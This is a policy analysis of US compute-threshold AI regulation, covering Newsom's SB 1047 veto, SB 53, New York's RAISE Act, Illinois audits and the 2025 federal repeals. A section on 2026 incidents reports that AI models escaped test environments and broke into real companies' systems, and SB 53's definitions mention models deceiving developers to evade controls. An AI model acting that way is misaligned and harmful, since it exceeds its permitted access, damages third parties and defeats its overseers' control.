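Newsom (2024) begins his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then describes the dispute as being over whether to regulate by cost and computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The final bill did both, using cost and computation to determine which developers had to assess their models and barring those developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

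Newsom first objects that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He offers no evidence for this prediction, and the same could happen with any law that covers part of a problem, including the more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month.

Newsom's next argument, and his best, is that smaller, specialized models may prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. Biological models can pose serious risks with far less compute than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its leading general-purpose models stayed below that threshold. But Newsom ends the same sentence by warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Extending the bill to smaller models would have made that problem worse.

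Newsom also objects that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Setting matters a great deal for some harms, and a Wall Street Journal report on the veto gave the example of small models that handle electrical grids or medical records while larger ones answer customers' questions. Setting matters much less for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon can get it from an ordinary chatbot.

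He also objects that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill would have covered a large model used only for simple tasks, but its duties applied to the model as a whole, so a developer that had assessed the model would not have needed a new assessment for each task.

Newsom's last complaint is that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to mean a study of how AI is improving and how quickly. Legislators had offered little evidence for choosing 10^26 as the threshold. The bill did require the agency to revise it every year in light of technical developments and scientific literature, though only from 2027. In the same paragraph, Newsom also says California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Acting before one happens means accepting incomplete evidence,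 and he doesn't say how much would be enough.

Newsom's complaints are mainly that the bill covered too little, missing dangerous small models and risky uses of ordinary ones. Industry had mainly argued that it covered too much and would burden startups, open-source developers and harmless large models. Newsom does not mention startups, open weights, the shutdown duty or the cost of compliance. Judging by the message, he objects to the compute trigger but accepts the bill's duties. He supports much of what industry opposed, including safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors, and he rejects the view that California has no role in matters of national security.

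### Whether Newsom meant it

Mowshowitz argues that Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill covered too little, can't be the real one. If it were, Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold or none, and Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that he would have been less likely to. He also points out that only weeks earlier Newsom had warned about the bill's "chilling effect", which is a concern about covering too much. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

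This is a strong argument against the idea that Newsom simply wanted more models covered, but a weaker one against the idea that he thought compute was the wrong trigger. Someone who wants to regulate AI by its uses could consistently dislike a threshold of 10^26 and dislike 10^25 even more, since the lower threshold would cover more harmless models and still ignore how people use them. Mowshowitz found one commentator, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought at least part of the message was sincere. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but warned that regulating every use could be worse. California already required companies bidding for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

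Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, takes no account of how people use a model, and applies its fuller duties only to companies with large revenues. If the trigger had been his decisive objection, we would expect him to have objected to SB 53 as well. SB 53 differs mainly in having much lighter duties, which suggests that his real concern in 2024 was the burden of SB 1047's duties. But the expert report he commissioned after the veto had since defended thresholds, and it may have changed his mind.

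The lobbying campaign could explain Newsom's concern about burdens. Meta, OpenAI, Google, a16z and the main trade groups opposed the bill, and Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, that SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, concluded that lobbyists controlled Newsom.

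Companies pressed Newsom hard to veto SB 1047, and he did, but no published document shows which conversation persuaded him. Supporters lobbied too. Elon Musk backed the bill, and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to sign it. Lobbyists may also have persuaded him with good arguments, so he could have been both influenced by them and sincere.

Members of Congress made a veto easier for Governor Gavin Newsom to defend within his own party. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him in August to support a veto. His veto message resembles Lofgren's criticisms more closely than industry's, since he and Lofgren both stress weak evidence and harms that are already happening. He rejected one argument common among the bill's opponents, that such rules belong at the federal level. The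 resemblance to Lofgren's criticisms suggests that Democrats in Congress also gave him reasons for the veto, though it doesn't show that they changed his decision.

Mowshowitz's remaining explanation is that Newsom wanted to help a future presidential campaign. Many people expected him to run, and a veto would please technology donors. But signing the bill would have pleased Hollywood donors and voters who distrust large technology companies, so his ambitions alone don't predict what he would do. The veto carried little risk of a public defeat, because overriding it would have taken two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill with more than that, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short, and the legislature never overrode him.

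Newsom most likely vetoed the bill because he worried about its effect on an industry very important to California, and because companies and senior Democrats reinforced this worry. He may also have sincerely doubted the threshold, but that was probably not enough to make him veto it.

### How much the compute objection changed

The objection to compute as a trigger had little effect on the bill's text. The threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP from February to September. The cost test and the fine-tuning limits changed which developers the bill covered, but they were responses to complaints about the burden on small companies and open-source projects. No amendment was a response to the criticism that 10^26 was arbitrary or that compute is a poor measure of danger. Most of the other amendments dealt with enforcement and would have made as much sense if the bill had used a test of dangerous capabilities.

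The objection probably influenced Newsom's explanation of the veto more than the decision itself, since it would also have applied to SB 53, which he signed. Citing it let him reject a safety bill while saying that he wanted strong safety rules, which would have been harder if he had cited the cost to technology companies. The objection also had merit, as the later evidence about smaller models shows.

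## The state laws that followed the veto

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. During that year, experts he had appointed advised against relying on training compute alone. The legislature still kept the threshold, but it dropped most of the duties that companies had fought over in 2024.

### The California Report's advice on thresholds

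Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the month of the veto, and a group led by Fei-Fei Li and two others published it in June 2025. Joseph Gonzalez, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. The group took no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to decide first what a rule is for, and then to choose a threshold that fits. They distinguish four kinds:

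| Basis of the threshold | What a law would measure | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | Firms with up to 10 employees keep fewer records of workplace injuries |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent | Factories need a permit above a certain tonnage of pollution |
| Model | Results on tests, such as finding software flaws | Children's products may contain only so much lead |
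| Impact | How many people use a model, and for what | EU rules are stricter for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

A legislature that wants to spare startups would use revenue or head count, and one that wants to prevent misuse would use tests of dangerous capabilities. Legislators also have to consider how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know their compute early and measure it easily. Capability tests are better suited to preventing misuse, but the results come late and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

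The group concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". It gave some of the same reasons as Hooker's essay: any threshold goes out of date as methods improve, and developers increasingly spend compute when a model answers rather than when they train it. It also noted that models for text, images and video need very different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. The group thought compute may work best as a cheap first filter, if legislators use it at all. It sharpened its criticism from the March draft after receiving more than 60 comments. Commenters disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws.

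The group was also wary of using revenue as a threshold. It called general tests of a developer's size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a risky model, as DeepSeek had shown, and because such tests can cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 later combined compute with revenue, which followed the group's advice not to use compute alone but added a measure the group had warned against.

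### How SB 53 narrowed

SB 53, which Senator Wiener also wrote, began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. He added the safety provisions in early July 2025, three weeks after the report came out. Two analyses that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for Assembly hearings, both titled *SB 53* (2025), show how the legislature changed those provisions. The first is dated July 16, and the second is dated September 11, six days after the last major amendments.

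| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Which of a covered developer's models count | All its general-purpose models | Only those above 10^26 FLOP |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or injury |
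| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summarized to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Casualties that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The second analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns", though it doesn't link each change to a particular opponent. The change in the last row broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold. The September text also added the lighter duties for smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP, whose short reports list facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. In July the committee had proposed exempting developers with less than $100 million in revenue altogether.

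The law relies on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 relied on a duty of care. A large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard that its methods have to meet. Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

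The July draft treated shutdown the same way. It would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but it would not have required them to have that ability. The committee's September summary no longer lists the disclosure requirement.

These changes removed most of the open-weight objection. A developer that publishes its weights owes no duty of care for what others do with them and doesn't need a shutdown switch. According to CSIS, SB 53 also omits the duties that SB 1047 would have placed on cloud-computing companies and auditors. The amendments also excluded risks from information already available in similar form outside AI models, a version of the marginal-risk test that advocates of openness had asked for.

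SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in its political reception as well as its duties. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0. The University of California registered its support, although many of its researchers had written against SB 1047.

### What the remaining opponents wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed SB 53 in September unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter that the committee reproduces, they asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, stronger protection of trade secrets, and a statement that a developer is not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error.

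Their first demand, however, was that the bill "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the California Report's warning about DeepSeek and argued that the revenue test let dangerous models from small companies escape the fuller duties. That criticism is sound, but acting on it would extend those duties to startups, the reverse of what startups and their investors had wanted since 2024. The legislature kept the revenue test. It could not have satisfied both groups, since they disagreed about whether the duties should depend on a model's danger or its developer's ability to pay.

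### Concessions on the trigger and concessions on the duties

| Difference from SB 1047 | Objection it met | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million revenue test | Startups can't afford the duties | Trigger |
| Yearly review of the definitions | The number goes out of date | Trigger, but only by recommendation |
| No agency can change the number | Investors can't rely on the exemption | Trigger |
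| Disclosure instead of a duty of care | Developers can't answer for every misuse | Duty |
| No shutdown requirement | Nobody could release open weights | Duty |
| No audits | Too costly, and no settled standards | Duty |
| Smaller fines | The state would punish honest mistakes | Duty |

None of the changes to the trigger made it a better indicator of danger. The revenue test spares small companies, but it also reduces the number of models whose developers must do more than publish basic facts. The yearly review only nominally addresses the complaint about outdated numbers, because the Department of Technology can recommend changes but not make them. It may recommend replacing compute with a test of capabilities, and it must weigh the three practical considerations listed in the California Report.

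The July draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer every year from 2027. Extending the law to poorly funded developers, or to those well behind the frontier, would still have required a new statute. The state could then have lowered an outdated compute threshold for rich companies without threatening startups. Removing this power gave investors certainty but made the threshold harder to correct.

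The July draft also used compute differently. A developer would have come under the law once one of its models passed 10^26 FLOP, and its duties would then have covered all its general-purpose models. If it left some out of its safety plan because they posed no serious risk, it would have had to explain how it decided. Compute would have been a first filter for identifying companies, followed by a judgment about risk, much as Heim and Koessler and the California Report recommended. The final law covers only models above the threshold. SB 1047 had changed in the same direction in 2024, when the legislature removed its test of equivalent performance. Both sets of amendments gave industry more certainty and made the bills more dependent on compute.

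### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finalized SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Finally enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
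| Money test | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Also a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

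The bar on dangerous releases was the provision most like SB 1047, and developers of open models had the most to fear from it. Removing it and cutting the fines made the bill less strict. The California committee had also described the New York bill as protecting whistleblowers, including contractors, but CSIS lists RAISE as one of the few frameworks without such protection. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and gained a specialized office, so the final law is still slightly stricter than California's.

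Only the change to the money test affected who was covered, and it tied coverage less closely to danger. The June bill would have covered a new laboratory that had raised $2 billion, sold nothing, and spent $150 million on computing for a model of 2×10^26 FLOP. The final law does not cover that laboratory, but it does cover a company with $600 million in revenue and an identical model. California would at least require the laboratory to report incidents.

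Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark with California. Uniformity benefits developers, who can write one framework for both states, but it also means that New York's threshold repeats any mistake in California's.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois copied the threshold and the revenue test in 2026 but added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. AEI groups the three states' laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the audit is the main difference in Illinois's law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York and Illinois were both considering yearly audits in 2025, but only Illinois enacted them.

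OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law even though it requires audits, which suggests that companies may accept a compute threshold even when the duties are not light. Both companies could easily afford the audits, and the law's revenue test spared startups the cost.

### Which developers and models the threshold covered

SB 53 leaves each developer to work out whether it is covered, and the committee's summary lists no duty to join a public register. The California Report had warned about this arrangement. Under an earlier New York AI rule, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few reported anything.

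Epoch AI estimates that three models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The two clearest cases are xAI's, so on public evidence xAI is the company most likely to be covered. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself a frontier developer or is acting like one out of caution. OpenAI and Google meet the revenue threshold, and it would be surprising if neither had started a training run of that size, but they have not published their training compute.

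California's law covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10^26 FLOP, but requires reports only on models above that threshold. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute, the company could release several of the best models in the world without having to report on any of them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but for models below the threshold it does so voluntarily.

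Likewise, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident that involves a model above the threshold, but the law only encourages it to report incidents that involve its other models. The public can't see how often developers file either kind of report, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary by January 1, 2027, when the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are also due.

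### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, reports dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

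SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of these cases, whatever the compute of the models. It defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
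- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks into a company's database and injures nobody, the incident fits none of these unless the model also deceived its own developer. The July 2025 text would have counted a loss of control that damaged someone's property or finances, so it might have covered a costly break-in. It also applied to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models. The September amendments removed both provisions.

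Industry was only partly to blame for that choice. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable events, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and widening it as regulators learned more. But the list was so narrow that the state could not count on hearing about the most alarming events of the law's first year. Lowering the compute threshold would not have helped, because the definition of an incident would still have excluded them.

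### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Newsom responded on September 18, 2026 with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on changing the state's AI laws in at least four ways:

1. Independent verifiers would work inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers and carry out periodic audits.
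2. Independent verifiers would check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep testing whether it worked.
4. Reportable incidents would include a range of losses of control, including the kinds that large developers had recently disclosed.

The order also set deadlines for two laws Newsom had signed that month. By May 2027 the agency must publish the criteria for approving verification organizations under SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes these organizations as "effectively super-auditors". Technology trade associations had opposed SB 813 too.

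LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The order uses SB 53's terms "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", both of which are defined by 10^26 FLOP. Newsom was therefore asking about audits and a shutdown switch for companies selected by a compute threshold, the combination he had rejected in 2024. This bears on why he rejected one compute-based bill and signed another. None of the order's four questions is about whether the threshold is in the right place. That omission would be strange if his main objection to SB 1047 had been its trigger, but it is what one would expect if he had mainly feared the burden and the incidents had since persuaded him that it was worth bearing.

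The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The recommendations in the governor's announcement go further than the order:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The bill set requirements for each developer's plan | Developers choose their own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
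| Independent checks | Yearly audits | None | Testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | Developers must be able to do it, and the state may order it in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury | More kinds of incident |
| AI that designs its own successor | No rule | No rule | The state may cap its development and use |

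The recommendation of standards for "all AI companies" is the most relevant to the threshold. Taken literally, it would put a developer of a small biological model under the same baseline as Google. That would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small models, but it would also bring back the burden on startups that the revenue test removed. A baseline that required little of low-risk developers could avoid that burden, but lawmakers would then need another test to determine which developers should have to do more, and compute would be one option.

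People outside the governor's office also supported stronger verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group that Scott Singer led, appeared a week earlier. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but says California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. It also treats which companies the law should cover as one of the state's main choices in implementing it. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read its advice with some care, although more outside checking would also bind both companies.

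If the legislature adopts these heavier duties and keeps the same threshold, the objections to the trigger will matter more than they did under SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any such bill.

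## Competitiveness and the repeal of compute-based rules from 2025

The federal government abandoned its compute thresholds in 2025, while three states were writing such thresholds into law. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January, and his Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May. Officials defended these decisions as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, especially ahead of China.

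### The argument in premises

The competitiveness argument has four premises:

1. Whichever country leads in AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Safety rules slow down developers in the country that adopts them.
3. Developers in rival countries won't have to follow those rules.
4. The lead a country gives up is worth more than the harm the rules prevent.

The competitiveness objection concludes that compute-triggered duties do a country more harm than they prevent. Vice President JD Vance relied on part of this argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

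People who want strict controls often agree that the United States should keep its lead in AI. Biden's Commerce Department used that goal as part of its justification for the Diffusion Rule, and concluded that the country should guard its best models more closely. The goal also supports a duty to protect model weights from theft, since a rival that steals a leading model catches up without paying to develop its own.

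Whether the second premise is true depends on the duty. Publishing a safety framework need not delay a model. In December 2026, closed models led the best Chinese open model by 93 days. A 30-day review before release would use up about a third of that lead, and a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. But the delay would not grow with each new model as long as the developer continued its research while it waited.

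The third premise is only partly true. A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe or California is subject to the same law there as an American one, although regulators can more easily fine a company with local offices. Since 2023, China has also required developers of chatbots for the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the government. But these rules mainly control political content, so they probably do little to slow the training of large models.

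The fourth premise requires comparing the time American developers lost to the compute-triggered duties with the harm those duties might have prevented. The administration estimated neither in its 2025 orders and announcements.

As stated, the competitiveness argument applies to the duties themselves, whatever triggers them. A high compute threshold even reduces the burden, because it exempts almost every developer. But one version of the argument does concern compute. American companies can buy more advanced chips than Chinese companies can, so they can train larger models, while US export controls push Chinese companies to do more with less compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore cover mostly American developers even if every country adopted it.

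### How DeepSeek affected the argument

The Chinese company DeepSeek made that version of the argument more persuasive. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model and put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

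Opponents of regulation concluded that China was too close behind for the United States to slow down. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier, but it isn't evidence that rules had held American companies back. While DeepSeek was catching up, American developers had almost no compute-triggered duties beyond reporting to the government.

Critics of compute thresholds drew a different lesson. V3's training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tasks, although Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute only five months earlier. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 2.1 in five months:

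6^(5/12) ≈ 2.1

Part of the remaining difference arises because Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only about 5% of its parameters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs. Even so, a model well below both thresholds had become a serious competitor, which was good evidence that the thresholds would miss capable models.

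The two lessons lead to opposite recommendations. The law should cover fewer models if China's progress means that American developers can't take on safety duties without falling behind, but more if R1 shows that dangerous models may need little compute. The broader coverage would include DeepSeek's models when the company offers them in the United States.

Both sides of the debate over chip exports could also cite DeepSeek. Some people concluded from the company's success that export controls had failed. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, which suggests that the controls were limiting what he could build. The Trump administration kept restricting chip exports, so it evidently still thought that computing power mattered in the rivalry with China, whatever it thought of thresholds for training compute.

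### The federal acts of 2025

The table lists the main federal acts and proposals of 2025. The last column gives the role of the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger.

| Act | Compute-triggered duties affected | Main stated reasons | Objection to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 20 | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | None specific to AI | Absent from the text; possibly a supporting reason |
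| Replacement order, January 23 | Further actions under Biden's order | American dominance; freedom from ideological bias | Absent |
| Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, May 13 | Export licences for closed weights above 10^26 FLOP | Burden, innovation, diplomacy | Absent |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, rejected July 1 | Any that states might adopt | Conflicting state laws; competition with China | Absent |
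| AI Action Plan, July 23 | None directly | Bureaucracy; value of American open models | Absent |
| Order against state AI laws, December 11 | State laws such as SB 53 | Conflicting state laws; competition; ideological bias | Absent |

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. It was the 59th item on a list of revoked measures, and Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cites the revocation as section 2(ggg) of the new order. In the introduction, Trump attacked Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate, but did not discuss AI. He had promised supporters in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 claimed that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day of the revocation, too late to have caused it.

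The objection to compute thresholds may have influenced the repeal privately. Andreessen, who complained that the Biden administration wanted to restrict mathematics, advised Trump's team after the election. But officials who objected only to the threshold could have kept Biden's order. It told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department issued its first definition. Trump's officials could have raised the threshold, or replaced it with a test of capabilities, without ending the duty to report.

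Three days later, Trump signed the replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also makes it policy to strengthen America's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*. An accompanying fact sheet described Biden's requirements as unnecessarily burdensome. These objections concern the duties the earlier order imposed and its politics.

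### How the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, which it limited by the number and speed of the chips. A separate part created the first US export control on the weights of AI models. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text from the Commerce agency that runs export controls, sets out how the control worked:

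1. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total.
2. The Bureau would normally approve exports to 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and normally refuse them elsewhere.
3. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions. China was among the exceptions.
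4. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.
5. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

The Bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It said it chose 10^26 because controlling smaller models would have achieved little, since companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it considerably easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. That forecast was uncertain, but the Bureau explained its choice of number, which earlier policymakers had not done, according to Hooker.

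The Bureau exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models, including those to small companies building translation tools and to safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now. Users could also train an open model further, up to a limit, without the result becoming subject to the control.

The exemption created a problem for a fixed threshold. If anyone could download an open model as good as a controlled closed one, a foreign government would have no reason to steal the closed one. The rule therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If N is that number, the control began at

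threshold = max(10^26, N)

The limit on additional training of an open model was 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. The values of N below are hypothetical:

| Operations needed to match the best open model (N) | Threshold for closed weights | Additional training allowed on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10^25 | 10^26 | 2×10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 |
| 3×10^26 | 3×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 |

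In the last row, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations no longer needs a licence once a better open model is released. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, since the government would control only weights that gave a thief something new. It also meant a Chinese company could loosen American export controls by publishing a good enough model.

N was hard to estimate because the number of operations a developer needs depends on its methods. V3 took 3.3×10^24 operations, but a less efficient company might have needed ten times as many for an equally good model. The rule relied on combined scores from widely used tests and let exporters classify their own models or ask the government for guidance. The threshold could never fall below 10^26 operations, so an excellent closed model trained with 9×10^25 would not have been controlled.

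### Why the Commerce Department withdrew the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision by saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

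The third reason, and probably much of the second, concerned chips. The rule limited how much computing power most countries could buy, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, had called it misguided in January. The announcement does not mention model weights or 10^26. In it, the Bureau also strengthened other chip controls and warned companies against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

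The repeal removed the control on model weights because it was part of a rule that the new administration and the chip industry disliked for reasons other than its use of a compute threshold. The rule had the only American threshold that adjusted to the capabilities of other models, and it exempted open weights. Critics had asked for both features in other laws, so the objection to compute thresholds would have been an odd reason to withdraw this rule.

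The administration later imposed a harsher export control on models. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted online access, but the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut it off for foreign nationals. The order was also much harder for a company to plan for than a threshold published in advance, because it targeted two named models. Competition with other countries can evidently be a reason to tighten controls as well as to repeal them.

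### Open weights in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made open models part of a competitive strategy. The administration wrote that open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It said that developers should decide whether to release weights, and that the government should create a supportive environment for those who do. It also proposed giving startups and academics better access to computing, and asked a federal testing centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

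DeepSeek's success had made this reasoning more urgent, since people who build on Chinese open models may come to depend on Chinese companies. The plan adopted much of the open-source advocates' case, but it did not argue that compute is a poor measure of danger, and it kept a role for government tests of the most capable models for national security risks. The Diffusion Rule had already shown that a policy can support open release and still use a compute threshold.

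### The attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Supporters argued that startups could not follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Many Republicans wanted states to remain free to protect children and musicians, and governors of both parties opposed the ban. Later that year, an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed.

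When the House voted on the moratorium, no state had enacted a law with a training-compute threshold, so such laws could hardly have been its target. The moratorium would have blocked them, along with many laws unrelated to a model's size.

After Congress refused, Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

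The order's example of a bad law was Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which has no compute threshold. A draft leaked in November had also criticized SB 53's purpose and cost, calling it a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe, but the final order left that criticism out.

The complaint about conflicting laws is stronger for laws like Colorado's than for frontier laws. A company that sells hiring software in every state could face many different definitions of discrimination. The three states' frontier laws are nearly uniform, so a single federal law would save a frontier developer only some work on audits and reporting deadlines.

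An executive order also can't repeal a state law. Trump can have federal lawyers sue states and can withhold some federal money from them, but preemption normally requires a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument days after Trump signed the order. The state frontier laws stayed in place.

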